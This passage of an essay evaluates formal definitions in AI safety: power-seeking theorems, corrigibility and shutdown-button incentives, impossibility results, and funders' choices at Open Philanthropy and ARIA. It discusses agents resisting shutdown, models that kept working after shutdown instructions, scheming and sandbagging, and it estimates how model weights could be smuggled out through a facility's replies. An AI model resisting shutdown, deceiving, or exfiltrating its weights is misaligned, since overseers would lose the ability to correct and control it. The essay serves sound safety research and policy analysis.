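In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result from optimal agents to those that settle for a good enough option or choose partly at random, as long as changing their goal can redirect what they do. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár published a further theorem in 2023. On the first return, this is the most productive definition in the alignment cases considered here.

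It did worse on predictions. The theorems count possible goals, but a developer needs to know which goals training produces, and these are not a random sample. Turner later decided that the 2021 paper was seriously mistaken to treat reward as the thing an agent pursues. In his view, reward works more like a setting that controls how strongly each training example changes the model, so a trained model need not pursue reward at all. He wrote that he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems", and agreed with an earlier critic that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. But he remains proud of the paper and thinks the theorems are informative about agents that really do plan towards a goal.

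In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to the leading theorems and asks what they imply about existential risk. An agent that prefers to stay on, as in the off-switch example, keeps its options open, but this falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity.

The precision of the work made one mistake easier to find than it would have been in an informal essay. Turner first claimed, without qualification, that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah noticed that he had misread one of his own results, and he corrected the claim.

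The theorems may also have changed some minds. When Turner expressed regret about the work, another researcher replied that they had often recommended the paper to reinforcement-learning specialists at DeepMind, because a formal conference paper was a much better reference for that audience than an older informal essay. Persuading those specialists would be useful if the informal argument is right. But the paper's formality is not evidence that real models resemble the ones in the theorems. Koblitz and Menezes make a similar complaint about the word "proof".

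### A formal treatment of corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to write a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to do its normal job until someone pressed the button, and then shut down. The agent should not prevent or cause a press, and any successor it builds should also obey the button.

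"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) examined utility indifference, which compensates an agent for being shut down. Suppose the agent's normal job is worth 10 to it and shutting down is worth 2. The designers add 8 to the value of shutting down after someone presses the shutdown button, so the agent expects 10 either way and has no reason to interfere. But if maintaining the button's wire reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, it gets 9.9 by maintaining the wire and 10 by neglecting it, so it lets the button stop working. For a similar reason, it has no incentive to give its successors a working button. The paper concluded that no known proposal met all its requirements for corrigibility.

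The work's main result was a clear statement of the problem, which later theorists have relied on. One of them, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, proved further theorems about when agents will resist shutdown. The work also gives engineers a good reason to distrust one tempting fix.

Formal work on corrigibility has had little influence on evaluations. The experiments in which some models kept working after an instruction to shut down tested the informal worry behind the 2015 paper. To score them, researchers needed a rule for deciding whether the model had shut down, not a utility function. A formal account of corrigibility also would not have settled the dispute over the experiments' contradictory instructions.

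### Two impossibility results

A formal definition can also show that two desirable properties are incompatible. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, using these definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
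- It is an *AGI* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The proof resembles Gödel's. Suppose system A always gives an answer when asked whether a program eventually stops. Someone writes a program that uses A to check whether the program itself stops. The program then runs forever if A answers yes, and stops at once otherwise. If A is safe, it can't answer yes, because that answer would be false. So the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove this, but A can never give the correct answer. A human can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI.

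The argument is sound, but it depends almost entirely on the word "whenever" in the definition of AGI. A single puzzle constructed to make A fail is enough to disqualify a system that surpasses people at everything else. People have the same weakness, since nobody can truthfully say "I will never say this sentence". The definition of safety is also far from the usual one, because it counts a system as safe even if it accurately explains how to make a pathogen or misleads by omission. Panigrahy and Sharan show that a similar limit applies if the system only has to give well-calibrated probabilities, so the result holds under one other definition of safety. They also acknowledge that looser definitions of all three terms could be compatible and still useful. So far, the theorem gives developers no quantity to measure and no obvious reason to do anything differently.

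In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) start from the more practical problem of whether an AI could find advice that helps only sincere users. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but listed several when the user claimed they were the target and wanted to prepare.

They model this as a contest between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI is much better than either at working out strategies, and three conditions can't all hold:

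- *Maximal helpfulness.* In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- *Non-maximal harmfulness.* In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker work out his.
- *No situational awareness.* The AI gives everyone the same advice because it can't tell who is asking. (The term usually means that a model knows about its own circumstances.)

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he only needs to solve such a system to find his own. So anything that lets the defender find her best strategy also lets the attacker find his.

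The second condition is very weak, which makes the theorem stronger, but the first is very strict. Even an AI that gives slightly imperfect advice fails it, and the theorem doesn't show how much harm a small loss of helpfulness would prevent. Mattsson and colleagues chose contests with a winner and a loser because helpfulness and harmfulness are easy to define there, not because they think most real situations are like that.

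The second model shows how much depends on such choices. In this model, the AI's advantage is knowing facts about the world rather than being better at calculation. There are four equally likely situations, and knowing the situation lets the defender win outright in two of them and the attacker win in the other two. If the AI always announces the situation, the defender wins half the time, no better than without advice. If it announces only the two situations that favour the defender and stays vague about the rest, she wins three-quarters of the time, even though the attacker hears the same announcements. In this game, the AI can help the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker at all.

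The theorem is still useful as a list of options, because a developer who accepts it has to give up one of the three conditions. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, asking follow-up questions that a sincere person could answer more easily, or deliberately giving less precise advice. They note that companies already restrict early access to their most capable models to approved customers. Those companies had given up the third condition before the theorem was proved.

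## How funders and researchers should weigh definitional work

Funders have to decide whether to pay for a definition before anyone knows if it will be useful. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI specialised in formal theories of how an ideal agent would reason, and most of the researchers who wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper worked there. Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review several of MIRI's papers. It tentatively concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could support.

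Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite its reservations. A year later it gave another $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had strongly praised a paper on logical induction. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Reviewers can judge whether a theorem is correct and original, but it is much harder to judge whether anyone will use it, and one enthusiastic review is weak evidence that they will. In 2024, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

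### How ARIA moved its money

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made a larger investment in formal methods, backing the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, launched the programme. The plan was to keep a frontier AI system inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA set aside £18 million of the funding for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part.

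ARIA stopped that competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said he had come to think it more likely than not that no team would win (ARIA, 2025). A dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him than when the programme started, because he now expected many of the capabilities it would have developed to arrive soon by default. He based this expectation on the trend across the last four or five frontier models.

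In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. The original programme hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. Her second reason for the change of direction is that she now thinks timely agreement is less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann has taken over as its director and Dalrymple is an adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

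The new tools include a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. ARIA is also funding databases in which many AI agents can build and check proofs at once, and ways to help people write and audit specifications. Ammann justifies the work on specifications by arguing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust comes to depend on the specification and its assumptions. Another part of the programme studies how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable.

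ARIA funds a good deal of definitional work, but its plan includes none on deception or agency. The plan's long list of possible applications covers operating systems, medical devices, power grids and vaccine supply chains, but nothing like an honest chatbot. One kind of specification in the plan limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This supplies the default that Dalrymple and colleagues left open in their definition of harm. It suits a power grid better than an adviser, for whom doing nothing means staying silent. Misleading advice could meet the specification if it left a patient better off than silence would, even if honest advice would have helped more.

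The programme also relies on safety work that isn't backed by proofs. One of Ammann's open questions is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, because how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A proof checker protects against a bad proof, but not against a bad specification that an unreliable AI could help write.

Other funders have spread their money across theory and experiments. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. It invites proposals from experimenters and from fields where researchers routinely write formal definitions, such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a $40 million call for technical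 safety research. Most of the call's 21 topics were experimental, including one on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. A topic on "conceptual clarity" about the risks came closest to definitional work.

### What experts rank highly

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports priorities that more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere identified and ranked through structured interviews and a workshop. At least three of these priorities don't require a theory of what an agent wants. A permission system for AI agents ranked third for importance, hardware that protects model weights and data while a computer is using them ranked fourth, and "formal verification of security properties" ranked ninth. The report describes formal verification as a way to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying data out without permission.

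The experts also wanted the field to use its terms more consistently, which supports developing better working definitions. But the sample is small, so the difference between ninth place and, say, sixth probably means little. Some of the authors also have a stake in the results. One co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendation on formal verification could expand the company's market. RAND, a research organisation that employs several of the authors, had reviewers with no such interests check whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

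*Expert Survey* asked 53 experts about 105 areas of technical safety and security research. Each expert rated some of the areas from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to reduce harm and how much progress $10 million could buy. Tests of specific capabilities, including deception, were among the most promising. This result supports work that mostly uses operational definitions, though only some of the 53 experts rated any given area.

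In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a RAND survey of formal methods researchers. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the survey's subject as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. That question concerns computers and software, so even a very optimistic answer would be weak evidence on whether anyone should try to define deception.

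### Where an extra pound helps

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the answer changes as proofs become easier to produce. It assumes that a guarantee needs an adequate specification, an adequate world model and a proof, and that the chances of getting each are independent.

| Situation | Specification | World model | Proof | Chance of a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs are easy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.081 |
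| … with a better chance of a specification | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.122 |
| … with a certain proof | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| Proofs are hard | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| … with 0.1 more for the proof | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| … with 0.1 more for the specification | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.012 |

When proofs are easy, work on the specification raises the chance of a guarantee by about 0.04, while making the proof certain raises it by 0.009. The specification project is therefore better value unless it costs more than 4.5 times as much as the proof project. When proofs are hard, adding 0.1 to the chance of a proof raises the chance of a guarantee three times as much as adding 0.1 to the chance of a specification.

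The gain from improving one factor equals the improvement multiplied by the other two factors. Raising the chance of a specification by 0.1 adds 0.003 to the product when proofs are hard and 0.027, or nine times as much, when they are easy. This is the best argument for spending more on specifications now, since AI made proofs about software much easier in 2026.

The calculation is not yet an argument for defining deception, because the world model also starts at 0.3 and improving it by the same amount would gain just as much. For a chatbot, improving the world model means finding out how the chatbot's words change what people believe, which is mostly an experimental question. The calculation also leaves out how much money it takes to move each number, and nobody has a good estimate of that cost for a definition of deception.

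The three factors aren't independent, either. A specification that mentions users' beliefs needs a world model that includes them, so a more ambitious specification can make an adequate world model less likely. If the chance of a specification rises from 0.3 to 0.45 but the chance of a matching world model falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the product stays at 0.081 (0.45 × 0.2 × 0.9), and funding the better definition hasn't improved the overall odds.

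An adequate specification may also not exist. Suppose the probability that one exists is 0.5 and the probability of finding it if it exists is 0.6, which gives the 0.3 in the table. More funding could then raise that number to at most 0.5, and reaching 0.45 would require a 0.9 probability of finding the specification if it exists. A funder who thinks an adequate specification probably doesn't exist should first fund cheap attempts to show that one is impossible.

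The calculation counts only guarantees, but people can also make AI safer without them. It gives a bad specification a value of zero, when one could do harm if people become less careful because they have a proof.

### Hedges, neglect and deadlines

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* for a mix of research, including formal guarantees, that would provide the best available safety methods whenever people turn out to need them. Proofs about what a system can reach or copy are a good hedge in such a mix, because they still hold if every test for deception has failed.

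A formal definition of deception is a weaker hedge against the failure of interpretability research and experiments. To apply one to a chatbot, a developer needs to know what the model or its listener believes, and would learn that from the same research and experiments. The definition is therefore useful mainly when they succeed.

Ammann also argues that developers can reuse a specification and a world model for successive AI systems, which spreads the cost. Reuse favours definitions that refer to behaviour, such as the one by Ward and colleagues, because a definition that refers to a network's internal states might need new research for each model.

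It is more useful for funders to ask what will happen without a grant than whether a problem is neglected. Neglect is a common argument for funding because the first few researchers on a problem can often achieve more than the next hundred. But people may neglect a problem because it is unpromising, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers suspected about much of MIRI's agenda. ARIA dropped its £18 million competition because it expected companies to develop those capabilities anyway. Companies also have commercial reasons to verify encryption software and to make AI better at proofs. They have weaker reasons to pay for a definition that might show their own product to be deceptive, so work of that kind is more likely to need a grant.

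*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* applies similar reasoning to security. It recommends funding people around the world to harden the systems others depend on for banking, energy and private messages, and to build tools suited to the AI of the next year or two. It advises against simply paying a few people in San Francisco to have AI mass-produce verified replacements for popular open-source software. It claims that formal methods would ease the short-term problem of AI-assisted hacking, not that they solve AI safety in general.

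Short timelines seem to count against funding work on definitions. Good definitions can take many years to develop, as they did in cryptography, and ARIA's programme ends in 2027. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, a funder may do better to pay for tests and security that developers can use straight away.

A good reply is that AI may soon do much of the research itself, and it works best on problems that people have stated precisely. In Anthropic's experiment with known bugs, the model did far better when researchers gave it the rule than when it had to infer it. A clear definition written this year could therefore be more useful than the same definition in 2016, because AI systems can now work from it. But AI may soon be good at proposing definitions too, in which case paying people to write them would repeat the mistake that ARIA avoided. People would still have to judge whether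 a proposed definition matches what they mean. A collection of hard cases with agreed answers, such as the bribed umpire and the salesman who doesn't care whether his claims are true, would be cheap to produce and would help people make that judgment, whoever writes the definition.

### Questions for a proposal

A funder can learn a lot about a proposed definition by asking:

- Who will use it? A named team is a better answer than "the field".
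- Which verdict or decision would it change? The applicant should be able to describe a system that people would classify, fix or release differently.
- What information does it need, and can anyone get that information for the systems in question?
- Which cases would show that it is wrong? The applicant should list some before starting.
- When should the work stop? An example is a date by which another group has tried to apply the definition.

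These questions suit applied work better than pure theory. Goldwasser and Micali might have struggled to name a user in 1982, but they could have said what would refute their definition, and they had a scheme that met it. A funder could reasonably keep a small budget for theory that answers only the questions about inputs and hard cases, and expect most of that work to produce nothing useful.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) does well on these criteria. It proposes special facilities for running AI models that a hostile state might try to steal. The design keeps the parts of the facility strictly separate, uses data diodes (devices that let data flow in only one direction) and applies formal methods to protect confidentiality and integrity. RAND recommends such facilities for national security and emergency response, so the users are clear. The decision is also clear,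 since someone must judge whether a facility is secure enough to hold a valuable model. Engineers can get most of the information they need because they choose the connections and protocols.

The specification also has an easily stated failure condition, since it is wrong if it leaves an outsider any way to obtain the model's weights. The facility's replies need particular care because it has to send them out, and they could carry the weights. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the facility sends out at most one million bits per second. Someone who controlled everything it sent could smuggle out the weights in about 93 days. So "data leaves only through the approved channel" isn't enough, and the specification needs to limit how much data leaves or restrict what the replies can contain. If a limit that makes theft impractical also makes the facility too slow for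 its users, that is the point to stop or to redesign the facility.

Cryptographers have already done most of the definitional work this project needs, so a funder would be paying to apply definitions with a good track record to a new system.

Thormann's definition of strategic deception is a weaker specification for chatbots. Developers might use it, since they want to know whether a model is scheming or just wrong. It would also change some verdicts, including the one on the seahorse emoji, but it is less clear which decisions it would change. OpenAI, for example, would presumably have fixed the grader behind GPT-6 Astra's hidden refusals whichever definition it used.

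Getting the information is a bigger problem, because a verifier would need to know the model's beliefs and desires and the origins of its internal states. The dependence on origins also counts against the definition, at least for release decisions, since two networks that behave identically toward users could get different verdicts.

A funder should therefore turn down a proposal to prove chatbots honest by this definition. A small experiment based on it could still be worth paying for, such as a search for an internal representation of what the listener will come to believe. If researchers had found none in several models after a year, it would be sensible to stop. The result would be useful to people building deception detectors even if nobody used the definition for a proof.

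### Verifiers, evaluators and regulators

A verification project needs a formal specification before it can start, and it should expect to spend a large share of its budget on writing one, especially now that proofs cost less. The specification can usually cover files, payments or network connections instead of beliefs. The project should pay outsiders to attack the specification, for example by putting old bugs back into the code, as Google DeepMind did with Signal. Funding work to define deception makes sense here mainly when the target of the deception is a program, such as an automated grader.

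For most evaluation teams, spending money on another control or a larger set of labelled transcripts will improve the results more than spending it on a formal definition. A team needs a rule that different people apply in the same way, a count of how often they disagree, and examples of what the rule misses. It might limit its work on formal definitions to a few days spent checking whether one suggests a missing control, as the definition by Ward and colleagues does for the sandbagging study.

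Regulators need more precision than evaluation teams do, because companies, courts and the public all have to apply the same words, and companies have an incentive to find gaps in them. They mostly need that precision in thresholds and reporting rules. A regulator could define severe harm, which Google DeepMind's safety case didn't do, and require developers to report any case in which a model's account of its actions contradicts the log. It shouldn't demand proof that a general-purpose chatbot never deceives anyone, since no company can supply that proof and companies would likely submit documents that only appear to provide it.

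If a company offers a formal guarantee, the regulator has to know that the proof applies to the system in use. Ammann lists this among the unsolved problems in ARIA's plan, along with how to check a proof without exposing the company's secrets. The regulator also has to decide who sets the acceptable level of risk. A formal definition helps by giving outsiders a number to argue about, as ε did for critics of the US census, but someone still has to choose the number. A regulator that funds definitional work should therefore also fund some way for the people who bear the risk to take part in that choice.
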